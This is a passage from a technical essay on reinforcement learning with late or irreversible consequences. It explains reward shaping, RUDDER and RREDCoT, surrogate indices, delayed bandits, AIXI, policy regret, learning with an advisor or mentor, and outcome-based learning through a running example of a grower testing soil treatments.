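If the designer uses the value function as the potential Φ, the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal-difference error. Klassen notes that setting Φ to the value of the best strategy would make learning easy, because every state would then have an optimal value of zero and the learner wouldn't need to look ahead. For a grid where each move succeeds 80 percent of the time, he gives the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as a rough substitute, which requires the designer to already know that distance and the success rate.

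For the grower, a suitable potential is the discounted value of the residues in her soil. She credits herself with 2.45 kilos on day 12 and subtracts 3 on day 32, when the actual 3 kilos arrive. If she wrongly expects the residue to add 10 kilos, B gets 12.18 kilos on day 12, and on day 32 she subtracts 10 from a harvest of 8, which leaves −2. Her best strategy hasn't changed, but only a learner that still counts day 32 will find it. A learner that looked only at same-day rewards would follow the bad forecast. The theorem's guarantee depends on keeping the late reward in the sum, so the theorem can't justify leaving it out.

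Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) similarly state that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the best strategy remains the same. That may be reassuring in a simulator, but slow learning adds to the regret of an agent that is never reset, and the theorem puts no limit on how slow learning can be.

### Moving the reward

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) moves the late reward to an earlier step. It trains a neural network with a memory to predict, at every step of an episode, the episode's total reward. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction since the previous step. A correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the true total, so the best strategies stay the same. With perfect predictions, no action would change the expected reward of later steps, and the learner could judge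 each action by the average reward it receives at that same step.

In one test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the correct first two moves bring an immediate reward of −50 and then 150 at step 20, while any other opening brings an immediate 50. As with the slow soil, a small loss now leads to a larger gain later. RUDDER learned this task much faster than temporal-difference methods and several kinds of shaping, an advantage they describe as exponential. Its results on 52 Atari games were more modest, with higher final scores than the baseline in 29 and lower in 23. It did best in games with long delays.

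The network trains on completed episodes, but the grower never completes one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that redistribution may introduce spurious rewards and that convergence to the best strategy is hard to prove.

Several later methods dropped the recurrent network. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists one that fits a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the episode's total, one that spreads the total evenly, and one that fits the total from a random selection of steps. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED, which estimates the contribution of each token (a small unit of text) from the internal state of an existing reward model, and T-REG, which compares a model's correct solutions with its incorrect ones.

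*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to models that write out long reasoning before answering. The reward comes only when a checker evaluates the final answer, often after thousands of tokens. The method splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, computes the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer and its solution. The increase in probability over a segment determines that segment's share of the reward.

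The researchers used RREDCoT to train a model with four billion parameters for 500 steps and compared the result with GRPO, a common method that spreads the final reward evenly over the text. RREDCoT did better on four of five mathematics tests, scoring 0.908 against 0.850 on the 2024 AIME competition, but did slightly worse on the 2025 AIME, scoring 0.583 against 0.600. The advantage is tentative because an AIME set has only thirty questions and RREDCoT's runs used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The method also needs either a reference solution or correct answers from the model itself, and an agent working on a problem nobody has solved has neither.

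### The surrogate index

Statisticians face the same wait when a trial's outcome takes years to arrive. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining two sets of data. A new trial assigns a treatment W at random and records early signals S and background facts X, but the late outcome Y hasn't happened yet. Older data contain S, X and Y, though perhaps nothing about the treatment. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the old data among cases with the same signals and background:

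h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated effect of the treatment is the average of h(S, X) over the treated cases in the new trial, minus its average over the untreated ones. Besides random assignment, the estimate rests on two conditions:

- **Surrogacy.** Among cases with the same S and X, the late outcome doesn't depend on the treatment. In other words, the treatment affects Y only through the early signals.
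- **Comparability.** Cases with the same S and X have the same distribution of Y in the old data and in the new trial.

Suppose a neighbour's records show that fields yield 8 kilos twenty days after a high soil reading and 5 after a low one. The grower tosses a coin to assign each plot to treatment A or B. The next morning, 90 percent of the plots treated with B read high, against 20 percent of those treated with A. The index is 7.7 kilos for B and 5.6 for A, so she estimates an advantage of 2.1 kilos for B nineteen days before the harvest.

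If B also attracts a pest that eats a kilo and doesn't show up in the soil, surrogacy fails and the true advantage is 1.1. If the neighbour kept his records in wet years, and in a dry year a high reading brings only 6 kilos, comparability fails and the true advantage is 0.7. A correlation in the records can also mislead her if the neighbour's high readings came from valley fields, which get more water. The index would then predict the valley's harvest for a plot on her hillside that reads high because of B, even though that plot won't get the extra water.

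She can't test surrogacy in advance, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. She can only add more signals and hope they cover every path from the treatment to the harvest.

### When an early signal removes the cost of delay

The surrogate index estimates an effect from a fixed dataset. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studies how early signals affect the regret of a learner that has to keep choosing. The learner picks one of K options and immediately sees one of S signals. The loss arrives d steps later and depends on the option only through the signal, so the model assumes surrogacy.

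The answer turns on whether the link between signal and loss is stable. If the losses for each signal are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the best achievable regret for a long enough run is of order

√((K + min(S, d)) T)

up to logarithms. If an adversary may change the link from step to step, it is √((K + d) T), the same as without any signal. To prove that the signals can be useless, Esposito and colleagues give the best option one signal and all the others a second one. The learner then sees nothing that it couldn't have worked out from its own choice.

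The link between option and signal, however, can change arbitrarily, even adversarially. B might enrich the soil in spring and deplete it in autumn, and the grower would see this in the next morning's test. Only the link between signal and reward, which she can't observe right away, has to be stable.

Their algorithm, MetaBIO, records past losses for each signal. When a signal appears that has at least d recorded losses, MetaBIO passes an estimate of that signal's average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm, as if the loss had just arrived. Otherwise it waits. With three signals and a delay of twenty days, it waits on at most 120 of the grower's choices, however long she farms. This waiting adds a one-off term of order d√S. For two treatments and three signals, leaving out constants and logarithms, the terms compare as follows.

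| Steps T | Delay d | No signal, or an unstable link: √((K + d)T) | Stable link: √((K + S)T) | One-off term: d√S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 469 | 224 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,165 | 224 | 1,732 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,654 | 2,236 | 1,732 |

Signals stop helping when they outnumber the steps of delay, because finding out what each one means takes the learner longer than waiting for the reward. In a simulation with 14 signals and a delay of 4, MetaBIO did worse than an algorithm that ignored the signals. A second version avoids this by ignoring the signals at first and starting to use them only if the accumulated delay grows large enough.

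### Where the forecast comes from

The grower can learn what a high soil reading is worth only from harvests that come weeks later. If she needs a forecast because her rewards are late, but can learn it only from those rewards, she seems to have gained nothing. *The Credit Assignment Problem* raises a general version of this worry. An agent needs good predictions to tell which of its computations are useful, but making those predictions already takes useful computations. Demski complains that learning to act therefore can't be justified without "circular reliance on epistemics", that is, on the agent's own predictions.

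In Esposito and colleagues' model, the learner still needs late losses to learn what each signal predicts, but it waits for them a limited number of times per signal instead of once per choice. This adds a one-off term of d√S to the regret bound, where d is the delay and S is the number of signals. After that, the grower can judge even a treatment she has never used by the reading it produces. This works only if the signals are few, they keep their meaning, and the learner's life is much longer than the delay. With three signals and a delay of 5,000 days in a life of 10,000, the one-off term alone is 8,660, and the signals are no help.

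Bootstrapping shortens the wait in a different way, by correcting each forecast with the next one. Once the grower knows that soil in a certain condition yields 8 kilos the next day, she can credit whatever produced that condition, then whatever produced the condition before it. If a new treatment leads into a familiar sequence of conditions, she can credit it the next morning. This requires that she see the full state and that states recur.

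Building up the first such sequence can take a long time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if all estimates start at zero and only the last step is rewarded, an action i steps before the end gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and that update is only αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. With α = 0.5, a delay of twenty days and a reward of 3 kilos, the first update is 1.4 milligrams. They conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. But the theorem covers only the first update, and later updates add to it. If the grower passes through the same sequence of states each time and the reward is always 3 kilos, the formula for repeated updates gives the day-12 action half its credit after 41 passes and nearly all of it after about 60. With a million possible soil histories, she would rarely pass through the same sequence twice, and the wait could be much longer.

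Correcting a prediction can take more rounds when the agent gives more weight to later rewards, which means a discount factor γ closer to 1. Pignatelli and colleagues describe how one full round of Bellman corrections multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing that error to one percent of its initial size takes up to 459 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999, even if the agent knows exactly how its environment works.

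She can also avoid waiting for the late reward by getting the forecast from someone who has already waited. The surrogate index uses old records, and RREDCoT uses a language model trained on text, plus a solution that somebody else found. This assumes that the old setting matches the new one in the ways that matter. An agent that does something unprecedented is the least likely to have comparable records.

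For most learned critics, no theorem quantifies how hard the forecast is to learn. In *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Griffiths examined three standard kinds of analysis, including regret bounds, and found that none has a step that explicitly addresses credit assignment. Credit assignment is difficult in, for example, a test problem where an agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, makes a long series of choices that don't matter, and only then finds out whether it is raining. Temporal-difference methods give most credit to recent steps, so they struggle more as the series gets longer.

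Arumugam and Griffiths propose a separate measure, misallocation, which compares how much information each step carries about the total reward under the learner's strategy and under the best one. Such a measure could show where a learner goes wrong, but a guarantee doesn't have to include one. UCRL2's regret bound covers late consequences without it because the algorithm's planning step assigns the credit.

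### A model of everything

Demski prefers AIXI, an idealized learner that Marcus Hutter designed around 2000, over direct policy search. AIXI is an extreme case of relying on prediction. It gives every computable environment a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It updates the weights as observations come in, plans ahead under the weighted mixture, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

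AIXI doesn't need situations to recur. It can use a single stretch of history to compare hypotheses in which B acts after twenty days with hypotheses in which yields decline with time. Its predictions also have a strong guarantee. If the true environment takes K bits to describe, the expected squared errors of AIXI's next-step predictions add up to at most K ln 2 over its whole lifetime. For a farm that takes 100 bits to describe, this bound is about 69.

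The guarantee covers only predictions about the consequences of actions AIXI takes. AIXI may be wrong forever about an action it never tries, and Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that this can keep it from ever becoming optimal. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain more reward than it loses. Suppose the grower reasons as AIXI does, with γ = 0.99, and believes a new treatment C has a 2 percent chance of yielding 7 kilos every day and otherwise ruins one day's harvest. A trial gains her 200 discounted kilos if C works, so her expected gain is 4 kilos and her expected loss is 4.9. She doesn't try C, gets no evidence about it and still gives it a 2 percent chance years later. If C would have worked, she misses out on 2 kilos a day for the rest of her life. A more patient grower would try C, but she would still skip a treatment if her prior gave it a small enough chance of working.

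Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 how strongly AIXI's behavior depends on its prior. The prior's weights depend on the programming language used to measure K, and the theory doesn't specify a language. For any computable strategy, they constructed a prior under which AIXI follows that strategy as long as it expects the strategy to earn more than some small amount of reward. The prior puts most of its weight on worlds in which the first departure from the strategy leads to zero reward forever. A grower with such a prior about A would use A every day, and every harvest would be consistent with her belief. Leike and Hutter also proved that every strategy meets one proposed standard of optimality, Pareto optimality, in the class of all computable environments. A strategy is Pareto optimal if no other strategy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

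*The Credit Assignment Problem* similarly concludes that little can be said for the strategies AIXI learns except that they are optimal by its own beliefs. When the task is only to predict, the effect of a bad prior fades, because the data arrive whatever the learner believes. But an agent's beliefs also affect which data it gets. If the grower sometimes tried treatments that her model rated poorly, she would find out that C works or that leaving A is harmless, provided that her farm survived the treatments the model had rated correctly.

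## Whether delay or irreversibility is the obstacle

An agent that tries treatments its model rates poorly may learn too late that a treatment does harm, or it may learn immediately but be unable to undo the harm. Both problems lead to large regret, and they are easy to confuse. A proof from 2012 separates them, because no learner in its setting has a useful guarantee even though feedback is immediate.

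### One choice that settles everything

Standard regret evaluates a rival's choices under the conditions created by the learner's own past choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how a learner could exploit this by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad." Suppose one treatment always ruins the next day's harvest, whatever the grower uses on that next day. If she uses it every morning, she harvests nothing from day 2 on, and neither would any rival who took over her field. Her regret therefore stops growing after the first day, the best result the measure allows.

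Policy regret lets the rival live its own life. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss at step t, between 0 and 1, which may depend on every action so far. For a learner whose actions are X₁, X₂ and so on,

policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

where the rival repeats a single action y from the first step to the last.

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret small in every environment. For any learner, let y be the action it is most likely to choose at step 1, and let p be the probability that it chooses y. Suppose every action has zero loss at step 1. If the first action was y, the loss is 1 at every later step, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, the loss is 0 at every later step. The learner's expected loss is then p(T − 1), while repeating any other action from the start gives zero loss. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which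 grows in proportion to T. With two actions, p is at least one half, so over 10,000 steps the learner's expected loss is about 5,000 or more out of a possible 9,999. Its standard regret is zero, because from step 2 on every action has the same loss.

A learner that always starts with A does well in the world where B is the fatal first move. The theorem is only that each learner fails in some world, which for this learner is the world where A is fatal.

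Feedback in these worlds isn't delayed, since the learner sees each loss before its next choice and the loss at step 2 already equals all the later ones. Even if the grower received a letter on the evening of day 1 listing every future loss, she would lose exactly as much, because she could no longer change those losses. So irreversibility is the obstacle, even if one objects that the fast feedback assumption fails because the first action affects the objective until step T.

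A particular learner can also fail in a world with no fatal moves. Arora and colleagues describe a world that simulates the bandit algorithm Exp3 and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that the simulation gives it. An agent running Exp3 there drifts towards choosing at random, so with two options it loses about one half per step forever. An agent that always chose the same option would do much better, because the simulated Exp3 would respond to the losses by steadily lowering that option's probability, and so its loss, towards zero.

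### Worlds in which the past wears off

The guarantee holds again if the environment has limited memory. An environment has memory m if the loss at each step depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. If the grower has to clean her sprayer whenever she changes treatments, the memory is 1. In the slow soil, where B adds to the harvest twenty days later, the memory is 20.

The remedy, as with the merged harvests, is to switch rarely. The learner holds each choice for a block of L steps, with L larger than m. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks an action, the learner repeats it for the whole block, and the algorithm then receives a single number, the block's average loss. To the algorithm a block feels like one round. If R(J) is its regret bound over J rounds, then the policy regret over T steps is at most

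L · R(T/L) + mT/L + L

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/L rounds, scaled back up to steps. The second covers the first m steps of each block, when the previous block's action may still affect the losses. Each of these steps adds at most 1 to the regret, and there are T/L blocks. After those m steps, the losses equal those of a rival that had always used the same action. The last term covers the final block, which may have fewer than L steps.

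For a bandit algorithm R(J) is of the form C√J, which makes the first term C√(TL). Long blocks increase that term and shrink the second. Setting L = C^(−2/3) T^(1/3) brings both to order T^(2/3), and the total is

(m + 1) · C^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

plus smaller terms. For Exp3 with k options, C is √(7k ln k). The learner doesn't need to know m to use this block length.

For the grower's two treatments and a memory of 20, the bound is about 45 × T^(2/3), which guarantees nothing for the first 90,000 days, or nearly 250 years. If she knows m, she can make the blocks longer and leave the first twenty days of each out of the average. The bound then falls to about 12 × T^(2/3) and starts to guarantee something after some 1,550 days. That is far sooner than the 115,000 years for a bound based on the soil's million states, but the comparison class is also far smaller, since it now includes only policies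 that never change treatments.

Regret still grew like √T when reports were late. Here it grows like T^(2/3), and Arora and colleagues had no lower bound, so they could not tell whether the difference was unavoidable or came from their method. They credit Merhav and others with reaching the same rate in 2002 for a learner that sees the loss of every option. Such a learner sees the loss A would have produced today on soil treated with B, which isn't the loss to a grower who uses only A.

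Assuming limited memory rules out lasting mistakes, as assuming a finite diameter does in the guarantees for Markov decision processes. If mistakes do last, m is as large as T and the bound is useless however the grower chooses her blocks.

### Twenty doses before the first sign

Delay and irreversibility can each be present or absent, so there are four cases. Suppose treatment A yields 5 kilos a day. A new treatment C yields 6 kilos on the day the grower uses it, but each dose later reduces the daily harvest by 0.1 kilo. She starts with C and goes back to A for good on the first morning she sees damage. Assume she always recognizes damage and knows its cause.

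If damage shows the next morning, she has given one dose by then. If it takes twenty days, damage from the first dose shows on the morning of day 21, after she has given twenty doses, and damage from the last dose doesn't show until day 40. Over 10,000 days, she loses the following amounts compared with a grower who used A throughout.

| When the damage shows | It heals after 30 days | It is permanent |
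|---|---|---|
| The next morning (1 dose) | 2 kilos | 999 kilos |
| After 20 days (20 doses) | 40 kilos | 19,921 kilos |

In both columns the delay makes her loss about twenty times as large. When the damage is reversible, the losses of 2 and 40 kilos stay the same however long she farms. When it is permanent, the losses of 999 and 19,921 kilos roughly double if she farms twice as long. So in this example irreversibility makes regret grow in proportion to T, and delay determines how steeply it grows. In the worst case she permanently loses 2 of her 5 kilos a day, and she is committed to that whole loss before she sees the first sign of it.

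She could instead give a single dose of C and then wait. Her loss is then about 997 kilos, so waiting removes nearly all the loss that the delay added. But she needs to know how long to wait, because a healthy field after ten days doesn't show that a treatment is safe if it acts after twenty. A single dose may also be a poor test. The soil might absorb ten doses harmlessly and die at the eleventh, or it might die at the first, which would put her back in the setting of Arora and colleagues.

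### Why no agent can learn every environment

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to an example they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't know beforehand which is which. Swapping the two actions gives a second environment. Any agent has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrongly in at least one of the two, so no agent can have vanishing regret in both.

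The class of all environments includes one where a given action leads to Hell and one where the other action does. Vanessa Kosoy, whose regret bound without resets assumed that traps don't exist, therefore holds that this class is unlearnable and that a theory of learning has to assume something about the world. What counts as a trap also depends on whether the theory treats uncertainty as ignorance about which environment the agent is in or as chance within one environment. If a coin toss inside the world decides which action leads to Hell, there is only one environment, and even its best strategy ends in Hell half the time. An agent there has no regret, though it is no better off than an agent that doesn't know which of the two environments it is in.

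Assuming there are no traps doesn't help an agent that may meet one. Another option is to give the agent a source of information besides its own experiments.

### Letting an advisor act

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand over any step to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent watches. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes that the advisor never takes an action that irrecoverably loses long-run value, and that it gives a probability of more than ε to some nearly optimal action. The advisor therefore has to be cautious but needs little skill, and can otherwise act more or less at random.

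The agent starts with N hypotheses about its environment, each paired with a description of how the advisor would behave if it were true. It picks one by posterior sampling and computes the best action under that hypothesis. Roughly, it takes that action itself only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis not yet ruled out, and otherwise it delegates. Because it delegates when the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor would do, the advisor's choice is evidence about which of them is true. This limits how often the agent has to delegate.

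The limit on the expected number of delegations is of order ln N / (δε), where δ is the probability below which the agent discards a hypothesis. Kosoy sets δ to (1 − γ)^(1/4). For an agent with γ = 0.9999, which cares about roughly the next 10,000 steps, δ is 0.1. With five hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the exact formula gives a limit of about 420 expected delegations over the agent's life. Regret over n steps, in the usual units, is of order n^(3/4).

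One reader, Michael Cohen, objected that the proof discards all unreachable states, so the result might cover only ergodic environments. That seems to be a misreading. The proof discards states that the agent can't reach from its starting point, but it keeps traps, which the agent can reach but can't leave.

A more serious limit, according to Kosoy, is that the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, which she calls unrealistic for human advisors. This requirement also makes the theory unsuitable for the use she cares about most, relying on AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. An extension allows "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal can be trusted, but the advisor must know how to avoid them.

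In the case of the twenty doses, the agent doesn't need to see the damage because it has an advisor. If C does lasting harm, the advisor never uses it, and the agent won't either as long as it is still considering the true hypothesis. The agent learns this from the advisor's behavior, not from the field, so it doesn't matter whether the damage takes a day or twenty years to show.

The agent still needs feedback to choose among the safe treatments. It observes its reward at every step and learns the rest from what follows its actions. Kosoy's guarantee still assumes fast feedback, because it holds in the limit as γ approaches 1, where any fixed delay becomes short compared with the period the agent cares about. The agent draws a new hypothesis every (1 − γ)^(−1/4) days, which is every ten days at γ = 0.9999. This interval is longer than the soil's twenty days only if the agent cares about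 more than the next 160,000 days.

In an earlier version of the theory, only the advisor could see the reward, and the agent achieved regret of order n^(2/3) without any reward feedback. But this required the advisor's most likely action to always be the best one, which rules out the uncle.

### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's agent relies on a list of hypotheses and a finite number of states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop both assumptions in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent can ask a mentor what he would do in the current situation. They also assume local generalization, which means that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor uses B on soil with an acidity of 6.2, B is probably also all right at 6.3. Formally, the loss from borrowing the mentor's action from another situation is at most a constant times the distance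 between the two situations.

The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. A low average risk isn't enough. With a 0.1 percent chance of disaster each day, the grower's chance of surviving 10,000 days is about 1 in 22,000. The usual guarantee, that average regret goes to zero, would allow this. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero.

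Their first result is that an agent in the worst case must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be nearly sure to cause a catastrophe, even with local generalization and a mentor who can avoid catastrophe for certain. A guarantee against both is possible if the mentor's strategy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. It is enough for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good predictor. Finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on the class's variety, also suffices if the situations the agent meets don't concentrate too heavily on a few points.

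The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding disaster to earning reward. It covers Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, some of which the agent may never be able to leave, and the agent is never reset.

1. A default algorithm predicts which action the mentor would take in the current state.
2. The agent looks through the states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor took the predicted action, it finds the nearest.
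3. If that state is closer than a threshold, the agent takes the predicted action. If not, it asks and does what the mentor does.

The agent also occasionally asks at random, so that the default algorithm has data to learn from. It sets the threshold and the rate of random questions based on its planned running time, and a longer planned time makes it more careful from the start.

Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and each then faces the consequences of its own actions. This makes it a form of policy regret that compares the agent only with the mentor. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, so the agent approaches the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. If n measurements describe a state, both are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

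| Measurements per state | Questions in 10,000 steps | Questions in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 31,600 (3%) |
| 2 | 2,150 (22%) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 10 | 6,580 (66%) | 534,000 (53%) |

An agent that needs ten measurements to tell situations apart would still ask for help at every other step after a million steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that this kind of dependence on the number of measurements is typical when a learner relies on distances between states. The agent needs to know only how far its situation is from the nearest familiar one, not how to encode it, though they concede that this is far from trivial.

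As for feedback, the agent's record contains states, its own actions and the mentor's answers, and no rewards. A harvest that came in twenty days late, or two hundred years late, would make no difference to what it does. This is the most complete escape from late reward so far, but it depends on another signal that is as fast as possible. The mentor must answer before the agent acts. In standard online learning the correct answer comes after the choice, and for a single fatal dose that would be too late. (An overseer who scores actions instead of demonstrating them raises a separate problem, whether the scores track the late objective.)

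The guarantee also depends on what the mentor already knows. If he has farmed there for forty years and has seen what C does, the agent never gives a dose. If C is new to him too and he likes the 6 kilos, the agent copies him and the field loses its yield, yet regret is close to zero because the mentor would have done the same. The agent benefits from what someone has already learned about delayed consequences, but the guarantee doesn't protect it from consequences nobody has seen yet. Kosoy's agent can at least do better than its advisor by choosing among the safe actions, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent matches its mentor.

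### Judging the agent on the life it had

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) respond by proposing a different measure, which judges an agent in the situations it actually encountered. They argue that a real agent never returns to an earlier state, so it makes little sense to compare it with an agent that had a different history from the beginning.

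A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's strategy, such as "use A whatever you were going to use". At each step t the agent has some history hₜ. Bowling and Elelimy compare the reward it can expect over the following H steps with what it could expect if it applied the deviation from that point on:

deviation regret = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[return from t to t + H with φ, given hₜ] − E[return from t to t + H without φ, given hₜ] )

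Both returns are discounted sums. If deviation regret goes to zero for every deviation in some set, the agent is "hindsight rational" for that set. With H = 0 this would resemble standard regret, since the rival starts from the learner's history and is scored on only one step. With a larger H, the regret also includes the deviation's effect on the next H steps.

The impossibility no longer holds in the world of Arora and colleagues. The first action matters only in the comparison that starts at step 1, which can contribute at most (H + 1)/T to the average. From step 2 on, no deviation would have gained anything.

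Deviation regret is also low for the grower who gave twenty doses of C. With H = 60 and no discounting, using A instead would have gained her up to 43 kilos in each of the first twenty comparisons and nothing in the rest. Averaged over 10,000 days, her deviation regret is 0.05 kilos, although she loses almost 2 kilos a day compared with a grower who never used C. Plaut and colleagues object to measures of this sort because an agent that enters Hell counts as a success, since all its actions there are equally good.

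Another objection, from *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), is that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to the learner. Bowling and Elelimy answer that their deviation regret has a clear interpretation, as how much the agent would prefer to have changed its strategy in the situations it actually met. They accept that it can't rank agents, because an agent with lower deviation regret may just have got itself into a situation where little is at stake. They recommend it for judging whether an agent adapts well, but they don't supply an algorithm that keeps it low in every environment.

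The measure doesn't remove the need for fast feedback either, because H limits how late a consequence may come. Over a stretch of 31 days, switching from A to C gains 31 kilos and loses only 6.6, because most of the damage comes after the stretch ends. An agent judged with H = 30 would have to keep going back to C while its field declined. In this example, a stretch has to last at least 52 days before C looks as bad as it is.

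The agent must also estimate what a deviation would have earned, and it can do this only from stretches in which it happened to follow that deviation. Bowling and Elelimy suggest giving more weight to those stretches the less likely they were, which works in principle if the agent chooses randomly enough. But if the grower tossed a coin each morning, she would choose A 61 days in a row in only about one in 2 × 10¹⁸ stretches. She would do much better to toss the coin once and keep to the result for the whole stretch, as in the blocks of Arora and colleagues.

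## What is lost when only the total outcome is seen

Tossing one coin per stretch works for the grower because she is comparing two treatments, each used for a whole stretch. It doesn't help if the best strategy is a particular sequence of treatments. Suppose a crop needs A on some of twenty mornings and B on the others, and yields nothing unless she gets all twenty right. This is a combination lock with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. In the worst case she has to try them all, which at twenty days each would take about 57,000 years. If a light showed her whether each choice was correct, she would need at most two tries per choice, or 40 in all.

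In intermediate cases, one signal covers a group of choices. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies learners that get one reward for each segment of an episode. If the grower works out one group at a time, the most tries she can need are as follows.

| Choices covered by one signal | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 |
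| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

A single late number can also be enough if it measures partial success. Suppose she learns at the end of each attempt how many of the twenty choices were correct, but not which ones. She uses A throughout the first attempt, then changes one morning at a time and sees whether the count rises or falls. After twenty attempts she knows the combination, so merging the twenty results into one number does little harm here. The original lock is hard because the reward is the same for nineteen correct choices as for none.

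*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a similar contrast for learners that work from stored trajectories, the records of states and actions in past episodes. If each trajectory comes with a noisy total of the rewards from its H steps, and the data cover the best strategy's choices reasonably well, getting within ε of the best strategy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. For 20 steps worth up to 1 each and an ε of 2, that is 40,000 trajectories, ignoring constants. Seeing the reward of every step would reduce this number by a factor of H. But if each trajectory is labeled only with whether every step succeeded, any learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with good coverage and no randomness in the transitions between states.

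### Learning by acting, with one number per episode

A learner with stored data only has to interpret it, but an agent that acts must also find the good sequences. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard this is when the agent sees every state but gets only one number per episode. On average, that number equals the sum of the episode's step rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

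Their bound depends on the coverability coefficient, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a given strategy is in state s and takes action a at a given step. For each step, choose one distribution μ over states and actions that should represent all strategies at once. The coefficient is

C = min over μ of the largest d(s, a)/μ(s, a)

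where the largest ratio is over all strategies, steps, states and actions. If C is 20, one can in principle assemble a dataset in which nothing that any strategy experiences is more than 20 times rarer than it is under that strategy. The agent doesn't need to know this dataset.

With S states and A actions, C is never more than SA, because μ can give every state-action pair an equal share. C can be much smaller than SA. The grower might photograph her field every morning and never get the same picture twice, but if only ten grades of soil matter and the picture shows the grade, C is still about 20 for two treatments.

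For the combination lock, C depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the list of choices so far, each of the 2²⁰ possible endings has a strategy that is certain to reach it, so C is 1,048,576. If the state is only the date, C is 2, but the payoff is then not a sum of rewards for single steps, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Chen and colleagues' learner starts with a set of candidate value functions and a set of candidate reward functions. It repeats three steps.

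1. It chooses a value function and a reward function together. It favors pairs that promise a high total, but applies two penalties. The first measures how far the sums of the fitted step rewards are from the totals the agent received. The second measures how badly the value function violates the Bellman equation under those fitted rewards.
2. It takes the strategy that looks best under the chosen value function and runs H episodes. In episode h it follows this strategy for the first h steps, then switches to a fixed reference strategy. Comparing the totals gives it information about what single steps contribute.
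3. It adds the new trajectories and totals to its data.

At the end, it picks one of the strategies it has used at random. The number of episodes it needs to get within ε of the best strategy on average is of order

C·d·H³/ε²

up to logarithms, where d is roughly the number of adjustable parameters in the candidate functions. This is about H times as many as a comparable learner needs when it sees every step's reward.

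With two states and two actions, C is at most 4. For ε = 0.1, the bound without d, constants and logarithms compares with trying every sequence of actions as follows.

| Steps H | Every sequence: 2^H | Bound: 4H³/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.2 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 25.6 million |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 86.4 million |

For twenty-step episodes, the bound is no better than brute force. Its advantage appears in longer episodes, because H³ grows much more slowly than 2^H.

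The bound covers the number of episodes but not computing time, and the joint choice in step 1 is a hard optimization problem. Chen and colleagues have a simpler method for settings where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, known or unknown. In these settings, an accurate forecast of the remaining reward falls at each step by exactly the reward for that step, so the learner can fit forecasts directly to the totals without a separate reward function. With this method, the number of episodes grows with H⁴ instead of H³.

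### Why fitting the rewards first can fail

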